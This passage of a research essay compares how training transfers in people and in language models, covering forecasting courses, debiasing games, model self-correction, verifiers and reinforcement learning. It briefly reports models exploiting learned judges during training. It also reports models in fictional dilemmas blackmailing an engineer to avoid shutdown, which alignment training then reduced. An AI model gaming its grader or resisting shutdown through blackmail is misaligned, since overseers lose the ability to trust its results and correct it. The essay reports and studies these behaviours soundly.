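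The forecasting training improved resolution as well as calibration in both years, so trained forecasters had become better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The improvement therefore came not only from greater caution, which would raise an overconfident person's score without giving them a better sense of which events were likely. The confidence training in the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, by contrast, may have worked largely by shifting people's general level of confidence.

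A weakness of the four-year analysis is that it left out anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer. In the first year this probably removed more trained people than untrained, since 119 trained forecasters remained against 152 controls. But Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone in their analysis of that year and still found a benefit from training.

### Teams and the selection of top forecasters

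Working in a team helped more than training did. In the middle two weeks of a question, training lowered the average score by 0.03 or 0.04, while teamwork lowered it by 0.07 or 0.08. The project assigned people to teams at random, so the difference can't be explained by better forecasters choosing to work together. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. They also got extra instruction in how to do this, so the figure for teamwork includes some effect of training. In the first year, people who worked alone but could see others' forecasts did better than those who worked alone without seeing them, but worse than those in teams.

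After the first year, the project put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five elite teams. If they had done well by luck, they would have slipped back towards the average in the second year. They didn't, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that the same thing happened the following year.

Mellers and colleagues say that skill developed faster when top performers worked together, but the experiment can't show this because it did not put a random half of the top performers in ordinary teams for comparison. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for regular teams. Their advantage came from an unknown mix of ability, effort and working with other top performers, so it should not count as an effect of the 45-minute course. The project's victory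 should not count as one either, since Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit it to talent spotting, training, teams, elite teams, and algorithms that combined individual forecasts.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes the volunteers as above average in intelligence and political knowledge, both of which predicted accuracy. The course might help people who know less about probability either more or less than it helped these volunteers.

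### Games and videos about bias

Forecasting courses warn people about several biases at once. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested training that deals with biases directly, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Suppose someone bakes a good cake with honey, margarine and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, and thinks the honey made it good. A good test would be to use sugar instead of honey, keep the margarine and brown flour, and see whether the cake is still good. Confirmation bias makes it tempting to bake another cake with honey, which is a weaker test.

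In two experiments, people either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. The video and the game both explained three biases and how to avoid them. The game also made players commit the biases, gave them feedback on how biased they had been and included practice problems. The two experiments covered different sets of biases. The first had a follow-up test after 8 weeks and the second after 12 weeks.

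| Training | Change in bias score at once | Change at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | −46% | −35% |
| Video, first experiment | −19% | −20% |
| Game, second experiment | −32% | −24% |
| Video, second experiment | −26% | −19% |

The gains extended to forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught. But everyone in these experiments got training, so some of the improvement may have come from having taken a similar test before. Practice with the test can't explain why the game reduced bias more than the video did, but the game was twice as long, so its feedback may not account for the whole difference.

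Other trials suggest smaller benefits. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found 54 randomised trials with students. The average effect across the 41 they pooled was 0.26. All 54 trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods. Some errors also seemed hard to overcome, such as judging how probable something is by how typical it looks. Morewedge and colleagues had reported some of their largest effects on that error.

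A longer course may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) studied a university class that taught five rules over a semester, using rhymes such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses." Students committed to each rule in an easy case, then spent the rest of the semester learning to spot harder cases where it applied. Compared with students in other philosophy classes, they improved on four of the five rules by 0.9 to 2.0 standard deviations. The exception was the rule about the gambler's fallacy, a mistake few students had made to begin with.

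The difference was still large on new questions 16 months later, but only 94 of the 397 students took that test, including 28 from the class. Students had chosen their own courses, and the test had one question per rule, in the same format as before. The results show that people can remember simple rules for more than a year, but not that they use those rules when nobody has given them a reasoning problem.

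### A test in disguise

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge looked for that kind of use in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They offered the detective game to business students in Paris. In one of their ordinary courses, the same students had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race or withdraw. The teachers did not mention the game, and nobody had told the students the two were connected.

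The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no clear pattern. Another shows the temperatures of races without failures. Students have to compare the two to see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold, and those who want to race can easily stop at the first graph.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the 182 students who had already played the game chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The published paper reports this as a 19% reduction, while an earlier manuscript reported 29%. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments in favour of racing. They had played the game an average of 18 days earlier, and the racing problem looked nothing like the problems in the game, so this is better evidence of transfer than any of the working-memory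 trials produced.

Still, most of the trained students got it wrong. Students also picked their own session rather than being assigned one at random, and those who picked one before the case formed the trained group. More reflective students may have signed up earlier, and the trained group did score higher on a test of reflection. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for that score and for grades, and also compared only the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case. Among these, 48% of trained students and 73% of untrained ones chose to race. These checks make selection a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

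The result also rests on one decision by each student. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* cautions that it comes from a single field experiment and needs replication. A later study, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), used the racing case in a 40-minute lesson for 116 students and 56 analysts who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, but the study does not provide the needed replication, because it had no untrained group and gave the second test on the same day. Two of the field experiment's three authors also worked on it. Evidence of transfer is scarce in general. A systematic search found 12 adequate studies of whether debiasing lasts at least two weeks, and only one tested transfer to different tasks and contexts.

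### Rationality workshops

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit, had broader ambitions. Its workshops teach techniques for thinking, planning and changing habits, in the hope of improving people's lives. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared 135 participants' survey answers from shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. The surveys covered four areas, including well-being.

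Participants reported some improvement. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset, fell by 0.17 standard deviations. The largest change was in whether people felt their emotions helped or hindered them in pursuing their goals. CFAR wrote that question itself and covered the subject in its workshops, so participants may have learned which answer to give.

Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of this the workshops caused. People may sign up for a workshop when they are unhappy with their lives or already trying to change them, and many would have improved anyway. Those who gained most may also have been the most willing to fill in a second survey. CFAR considered surveying readers of a related website, newsletter subscribers or unsuccessful applicants, but decided against it. These people could have differed from participants in many ways. Admitting applicants at random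 is a better method, which CFAR had tried on a very small scale in 2012.

### Why these programmes did better than memory drills

Training in forecasting and resisting bias probably worked because it taught rules people could apply directly to the test. The rule "find out how often this kind of thing happens" is as useful for a question about Italian politics as for one about the South China Sea. Practicing n-back gives people no comparable rule to use on a matrix puzzle. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that training transfers when tasks share elements, although here the shared element is a way of reasoning that applies to widely different subjects.

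Some evidence from the tournament supports this. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could label their explanations with the principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar cases were more accurate, but those that used principles from a newer module on political science were not. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so the difference may partly reflect the questions they used it for.

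Both trained and untrained forecasters saw their numerical scores, so scoring can't explain why the trained ones did better. Feedback was also slow, because questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Scoring mainly helped the researchers, who could use it to measure the small benefit of training and identify the best forecasters.

The programmes also had easier goals than working-memory training, which was supposed to raise intelligence. A forecasting course only has to improve forecasts. Most of its success would count as near transfer, because people practised forecasting and then made forecasts. Such skill can fail to carry over to other fields. Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge.

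### Whether trained people improved their own methods

Both trained and untrained forecasters became more accurate during each season. The trained group started ahead and kept its lead but did not clearly extend it. If training had taught people how to keep getting better at forecasting, that lead should have grown. Forecasters who returned from a previous year were also not significantly more accurate than newcomers. People who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, but this may be because more capable or interested people updated more.

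Some people do refine their methods. Kuhn (2014), who attended a CFAR workshop in May 2013, used its advice to build a system of software tools and daily and weekly reviews, and after "a fair amount of tinkering" stopped forgetting appointments. This is one person's account, and it describes a better way of organising work, not of learning.

The people running the programmes had more opportunity to improve the training. The Good Judgment Project revised its course every year, partly based on what its best forecasters did, yet the benefit was smaller in the last two years than in the first two. The questions and some participants had also changed, so the later courses may not have been worse, but there is no sign they were better.

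CFAR hoped to develop its curriculum scientifically, by trying variations and measuring the results, but it had too few participants. Dan from CFAR later explained that the organisation analysed its surveys in large batches because it could not separate signal from noise in the results of a single workshop. A simple randomised trial would need about 540 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. CFAR took about 14 months to collect its 135 pairs of surveys, and at that rate the trial would take more than nine years. Comparing two versions of the same workshop would take longer still, because the difference between them would probably be smaller.

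## Language models that check and correct their own work

CFAR had too few participants to test changes to its workshops. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run in which a language model produced 8,192 answers at a time and a program could mark them immediately. A model can therefore get far more feedback than CFAR could, as long as something can tell right answers from wrong ones. A simple program can do this for mathematics problems with known answers. It is less clear how far a model can improve when it has to judge its own work.

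### Three ways a model can use its own answers

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398 instead of 408. In self-correction, someone asks the model to review its answer, and the model writes a criticism and uses it to answer again. It may well find the mistake. But its weights stay the same, so it is just as likely to make the same mistake in a new conversation.

Filtered self-training, which STaR uses, changes the model's weights. A verifier removes the model's wrong answers, and developers train the model on the rest. DeepSeek used this method in one stage of training its R1 model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers had a partly trained version generate candidate answers, kept the best ones and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples.

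In self-grading, a model writes several answers to a question and scores each one itself. Developers train it to prefer the kind of answer it scored highly, and the retrained model then writes and scores the next batch. If training improves the model's grading as well as its answers, the scores become more accurate with each round. But a model that reliably gives the same wrong answer may also give that answer full marks, and training will then make the mistake more likely.

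### Revising an answer without outside help

Early reports that self-correction improved reasoning were misleading. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the models could change only wrong answers. Without this help, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 problems, but three other models also got worse on both GSM8K and a test of common sense.

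Other reported gains came from poor instructions in the original question. In one writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 44 to 67, partly because the request for a review contained clearer instructions. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the question, the first attempt scored 82 and revision lowered the score to 75.

Whether revision helps depends on how many answers were already right. If a share *A* of the answers is right, and revision corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and makes a share *h* of the right ones wrong, accuracy changes by (1 − *A*)*r* − *Ah*. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applied this formula to 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

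| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, questions about a passage | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |

Both Llama models fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because it had few right answers to begin with. At the larger model's rates, revision helps only when fewer than about 87% of the first answers are right. So as a model's first answers improve, its revisions have to become more reliable to avoid lowering its accuracy. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test.

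### What reinforcement learning changed

DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, almost entirely by grading its final answers. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns one point and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

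R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps, often after writing "wait", although nobody had shown it how to check its work.

Most of this checking doesn't seem to change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models did after they first reached an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the checks ended with the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also checked their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

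Examples of checking can still be useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on worked solutions, some of which stopped at the first answer and some of which re-derived it several times. Training on the longer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points more, but nearly all of that advantage came from better first answers.

Kang and colleagues did not count corrections that a model makes before it reaches any answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million pieces of reasoning for changes of approach partway through. They found that such changes were rare, seldom improved accuracy and did not become more common with training. But accuracy improved when they triggered such a change while the model was uncertain.

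Experiments with planted errors give stronger evidence that reasoning training affects self-correction. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed errors such as "1 + 1 is 3" either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. On average, 14 models without reasoning training corrected the error 64.5% less often when it was in their own reply. Reasoning models showed little or no such difference. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the difference in the models without reasoning training, so they had been able to correct these errors but had not done so.

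Tsui attributes this to the training examples. People usually write up finished answers and leave out their mistakes. A typical answer in the usual sets of training examples contains no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while a typical answer in one set written by a reasoning model contains 170. Retraining one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections removed 76% of the difference. Fewer than 2% of these examples were about mathematics, but the model got better at correcting mathematical errors too. By contrast, feedback on people's confidence has not reliably made them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even on the task they practised.

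Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Many of the mistakes they missed may come from gaps in their knowledge, which a habit of checking would not fix. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) also found that training on artificial errors did not teach models to correct their own errors, even when the artificial errors covered the plausible kinds of mistake.

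Reinforcement learning may mostly strengthen abilities that a model already has. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that even models not trained to reason at length often recovered from errors planted in their reasoning. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to teach models to correct themselves in Korean when they could not already reason well enough in Korean.

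### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can learn from its own answers only if the verifier that checks them adds information. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model writes 1,000 answers and 400 are right, the gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus 40%.

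| Verifier | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy of kept answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 400 | 0 | 100% | +60 points |
| Imperfect but useful | 320 | 240 | 57% | +17 points |
| Uninformative | 280 | 420 | 40% | 0 |
| Misled by plausible mistakes | 200 | 480 | 29% | −11 points |

The verifier can be less accurate than the model that wrote the answers, as long as it keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. If 90% of a model's answers are right and a verifier judges 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones correctly, about 95% of the answers it keeps will be right. Filtering can work with such a verifier because rejecting a right answer removes only one training example, whereas self-correction may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

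Song and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy improved when they filtered its answers using its own verdicts. On mathematics problems, the smallest models usually showed no improvement or got worse. Among larger models, those trained with more computing power generally removed a larger share of their errors, at least with the more reliable ways of asking for a verdict. On trivia questions, the gain was less than one percentage point at every size, presumably because checking an answer requires the same knowledge as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, only the largest models had a sizeable gain, and the accuracy of one rose from 9% to 26%.

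The gains soon ran out when Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on the mathematics answers the models had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. In the toy sum, this means *k* drops towards 0 after a promising start. These models dated from 2024 or earlier and had no reasoning training, so newer models may gain more before they stop. They may still reach a limit, because with the same verifier, the gap was smaller when stronger models wrote the answers, as their mistakes were harder to spot.

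### How training on unfiltered output degrades a model

If a model that is right 40% of the time trains on its own unfiltered answers, on average 60% of its training examples will be wrong, so there is no reason to expect it to improve. Repeating the process tends to make the model worse, because each new version learns from a limited sample of the previous version's output.

Suppose 1% of the solutions people write use some unusual method. A random sample of 100 solutions has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. If the sample contains none, a model trained only on it won't learn the method, and neither will later versions trained on that model's output. The same can happen to any other rare method or fact. Real training sets are far larger, which slows the loss, but Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Shumailov and others in which models trained repeatedly on their own output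 lost the rarer material and then degenerated.

Filtering doesn't fully prevent this. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, later versions of the model were more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to get at least one right answer in many attempts. The verifier may have rejected unusual correct answers. Once a model's attempts at a hard problem no longer include a right answer, even a perfect verifier can't select one.

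Developers can avoid the worst of this degradation by continuing to add human writing, test results or other outside information. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that a fully closed loop degrades, but that practical systems don't have to run one. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough.

### Which verifiers support improvement

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by how far a learner can trust them.

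| Verifier, from strongest to weakest | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | A program that checks every step of a proof | Few tasks can be stated formally |
| Running the work | A test suite for a program | Wrong code can pass the tests |
| Learned judge | A model that scores essays | It is limited by its own competence, and models can learn to exploit it |
| The model's own signals | Its confidence, or how often its answers agree | They are easy to game and may share the model's errors |

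They find that demonstrated gains follow this ranking, though they call it a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. Some of the pattern may arise because gains are easier to demonstrate in fields with good tests. DeepSeek's experience supports the ranking, since its developers avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks after seeing models exploit them during large-scale training.

A reliable verifier doesn't guarantee improvement, and some improvement is possible without one. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, a model's accuracy at coding rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though its reward came from a reliable verifier. In another, a model got better at coding by training on its own output with no verifier.

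The survey also describes four ways these loops fail. When a model grades itself, it can reward its own confident mistakes. A model trained repeatedly on its own output can degrade, as described above. A model that sets its own problems can settle on a narrow range that earns easy rewards. A model can also keep getting better at a task that is no longer worth doing, which is hard to notice because every score inside the loop still looks good.

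A little outside information is sometimes enough. In the Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work ten times. The amount of change from one version to the next fell by 55%, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the models rewording their work rather than making progress. Adding a single verification step in the third round made the amount of change rise again. But the study measured how much the text changed, and a text can also stop changing because it is already good.

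### How well models know what they know

People are fairly good at predicting which facts they will remember. Models also produce useful signs of whether their answers are right, but don't always act on those signs. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained a simple program to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The predictions were good enough to stop the model early without losing accuracy, though they transferred less well between subject areas.

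Zhang tested whether such signs could show when to revise. When the model Qwen2.5-7B revised every answer to questions about a passage, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%. When a separate program used the model's confidence and other features of the first answer to choose which answers to revise, accuracy rose to 86.0%. In another case, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but revising only the answers the program chose eliminated the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every program was tested on new examples.

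Training models to reason can worsen some kinds of self-knowledge. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, includes questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information. Several reasoning models were worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer these questions. Some wrote that they were uncertain and then gave a confident answer. This is not surprising if training rewards only right answers, because a model can then earn a point by guessing but not by saying "I don't know."

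Kargupta and colleagues compared models with people more directly in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), using the written reasoning of 18 models and recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. The people spent more time thinking about their own approach. Models often rechecked things they had already verified and used a narrower range of strategies on loosely defined problems, where a wider range would have helped. Speech and generated text are different kinds of record, and the study did not test whether people's confidence was more accurate than the models'.

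### Whether better metacognition is near

There are good reasons to expect quick progress. The effects of adding "Wait" and of prompting a new approach at uncertain moments suggest that models may already have checking skills that they fail to use. If so, developers only need to teach them when to use those skills, which should be easier than teaching the skills from nothing. Developers also have a commercial reason to try, since a model that checks only what needs checking would be more reliable and cheaper to run.

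But prompting has had mixed results. Kargupta and colleagues told models to use the kinds of thinking that had accompanied success on similar problems. Some models improved substantially, but performance fell almost as often as it rose.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, call one kind of metacognition the current weak link in AI, namely the ability to recognise the limits of one's knowledge and weigh conflicting perspectives when a problem has no clear answer. Models can sort mathematics problems by the method they require and, on easier problems, judge whether a step was in the right direction. They are worse at judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Johnson and colleagues suggest rewarding a model only when both its strategy and its answer are right, or adding checkpoints that make it pause when its confidence is low.

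They also doubt that training alone will be enough. Training usually scores what a model produces, not how it got there, so a model might learn to imitate wise decisions without monitoring its own thinking. The model's design may also be an obstacle, because it generates text one piece at a time without explicit planning. R1-Zero partly answers the first doubt, since it learned to check its work when rewarded only for final answers. But Kang and colleagues found that such checks rarely change the answer, and mathematics has strong verifiers that the problems in the article lack.

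Better self-monitoring would not necessarily improve how developers train models. Chen and colleagues cite a study of repeated training campaigns. The models kept the behaviour they had learned, but the process produced no knowledge of how to run the next campaign better.

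## Whether training in mathematics and code helps a model elsewhere

Developers do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming because these have strong verifiers, which most other work lacks. If practice in mathematics also made a model better at law or at designing experiments, training in a few fields with good tests could raise its ability everywhere. Otherwise, developers would have to train it separately for every kind of work. Such a spread of ability would be far transfer. In studies of people, far transfer almost vanished once researchers used active control groups. Models show more of it than people do, but the experiments on models have weaker controls, and some of the measured gain may come from learning how to answer test questions.

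### What developers hope will spread

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why tasks with checkable answers appeal to developers. A model can generate much of its own training material for these tasks, because developers can filter out the wrong answers. Developers also build virtual environments where a model earns rewards for the results of its actions. It can repeat tasks there far more often than anyone could in the real world.

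Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doesn't expect a model to pick up law from writing code. He argues that a system able to learn law, video games and drug discovery quickly has probably mastered a general way of learning, which it could use in other fields. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because it is in experts' heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous amounts of recorded expert work "in every single field and skill".

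Davidson's hope is about how fast a model learns something new. Most experiments instead measure whether a model trained in one subject immediately scores higher in another, which is easier to test.

### An experiment with mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, including its long written reasoning. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. The table gives the percentage each copy got right.

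| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
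| Recognising made-up claims | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both raised the mathematics average by more than 20 points. Reinforcement learning also improved all eight other scores, while imitation lowered six of them. By contrast, people who practised n-back in the human trials did not get worse at other things.

The gains from reinforcement learning were mostly larger on tests that resemble mathematics. Scores rose by 15 points in science and 11 in programming, but by less than 3 in medicine and less than 1 in following instructions. Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of shared elements would predict this, because science and programming problems often need several steps of exact reasoning, while a medical question may depend on knowing one fact.

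The large gain in planning probably has a cause other than better mathematics. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions that the larger model had written without its long reasoning, got the highest planning score, 69.3%, even though its mathematics average rose by less than 5 points. The original model may have been failing the planning test for some simple reason, such as not giving its answers in the required form, which any of the three kinds of training would fix.

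The planning test also distorts Huan and colleagues' summary measure, the transferability index. The index is a model's average percentage gain on a group of other tests, divided by its average percentage gain in mathematics and multiplied by 100. For the four reasoning tests outside mathematics, the copy trained by reinforcement learning has an index of about 80. The third copy has an index of 742, because it improved little in mathematics and its planning score rose more than sixfold. Without the planning test, the index for reinforcement learning falls to about 15, which is still positive transfer but much weaker.

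Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and found the same contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation across model sizes and families. They think imitation does more damage because it changes the model more. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own answers, whereas imitation trains it to write like another model. Measurements of the copies' internal activity only partly support this. On the four tests that need little reasoning, the average shift in activity was almost the same, at 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for imitation, although the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. A score as low as 2.3% may also mean that the model still had the knowledge but answered in a form the marking program did not accept.

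### What an active control would look like

Copies of a model make better comparison groups than people do, because they start out identical and don't try harder out of an expectation that they will improve. But training can teach a model to write out its steps, put its answer where the grader looks for it and then stop. These habits raise scores on many tests at once, so they can be mistaken for far transfer, just as the effects of expectation can be in people.

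The untrained copy in the mathematics experiment is therefore a passive control. An active control would be a copy that got the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks with the same answer format but little shared reasoning, such as finding a number in a passage. If the mathematics copy still did better at science, the difference could be attributed to the mathematics. Huan and colleagues report one model for each method, but a single run may turn out well by luck, so researchers would also need to repeat each kind of training several times.

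The distance between two subjects is also harder to judge for a model than for a person. A chess player who takes up Chinese starts with no vocabulary, but a language model has been trained on text about medicine and programming before its training in mathematics begins. The mathematics training may help it use what it learned from that text, which is easier than learning a subject from nothing. Tsui found that general habits such as self-correction can also spread from one subject to another.

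### New ability or better use of old ability

Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that a model produces, so it is unclear whether it adds any ability. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, conclude that current methods mostly don't. They found that the base model (the model before this training) could already produce the reasoning that trained models used, and that the range of problems a model could solve at all often shrank as training continued. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

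Training can make a model more accurate on average while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Given 250 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its chance on one problem to 60% and lowers its chance on the other to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but it can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets. Song and colleagues found the same trade-off in filtered self-training.

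Counting successes over many attempts can overstate the base model's ability, though. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 250 random guesses have a 22% chance of including the right one.

Whether training gives a model a new ability depends partly on what counts as new. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed about 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but for practical purposes it can now solve a problem it couldn't before.

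Training directly on that problem would not teach the model to solve it, because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. The model could start with three-step problems, which it solves one time in eight, and move on to longer ones as it improved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned order of tasks, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

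This dispute bears on whether a model's gains can compound. If reinforcement learning only makes occasional successes reliable, its gains end once all of those successes are reliable, and further progress needs new material from outside. But if a model can use each newly reliable skill to reach a harder one, as a child uses arithmetic to learn algebra, the gains can continue for much longer. The findings of Yue and colleagues concern the methods in use in April 2025, so they can't show where the gains from later and larger training runs end.

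### Progress on work that is hard to score

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

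Performance on the hard-to-score tasks is still uneven. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These two judgments are consistent only if a design can pass the bar without being useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

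Other evidence suggests that AI has progressed further on work that can be checked. METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, but limited this claim to verifiable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

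The gap looks especially large in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those the models managed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. But the gap does not directly measure failed transfer, because the benchmark figures are estimates and real work differs from test tasks in more than how easy it is to check. For example, real work may depend on a company's unwritten habits.

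Rising scores in every field also wouldn't prove that skills had transferred between them. AI companies train models on many subjects at once, and their spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer. If a new model is better at both mathematics and law, the mathematics may have helped with the law, or the developers may have added legal tasks. A pupil who takes lessons in ten subjects can improve in all ten without any transfer between them. A developer could separate the two explanations by training two copies of a model without legal tasks, giving only one of them extra mathematics, and comparing their legal work. To test Davidson's idea, the developer could then teach both copies law and see which needed fewer examples. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the leading models because they don't control their training.

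### Teaching reasons and drilling cases

Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, also depends on transfer, because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training would fix this. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

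| Training material | Amount (word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
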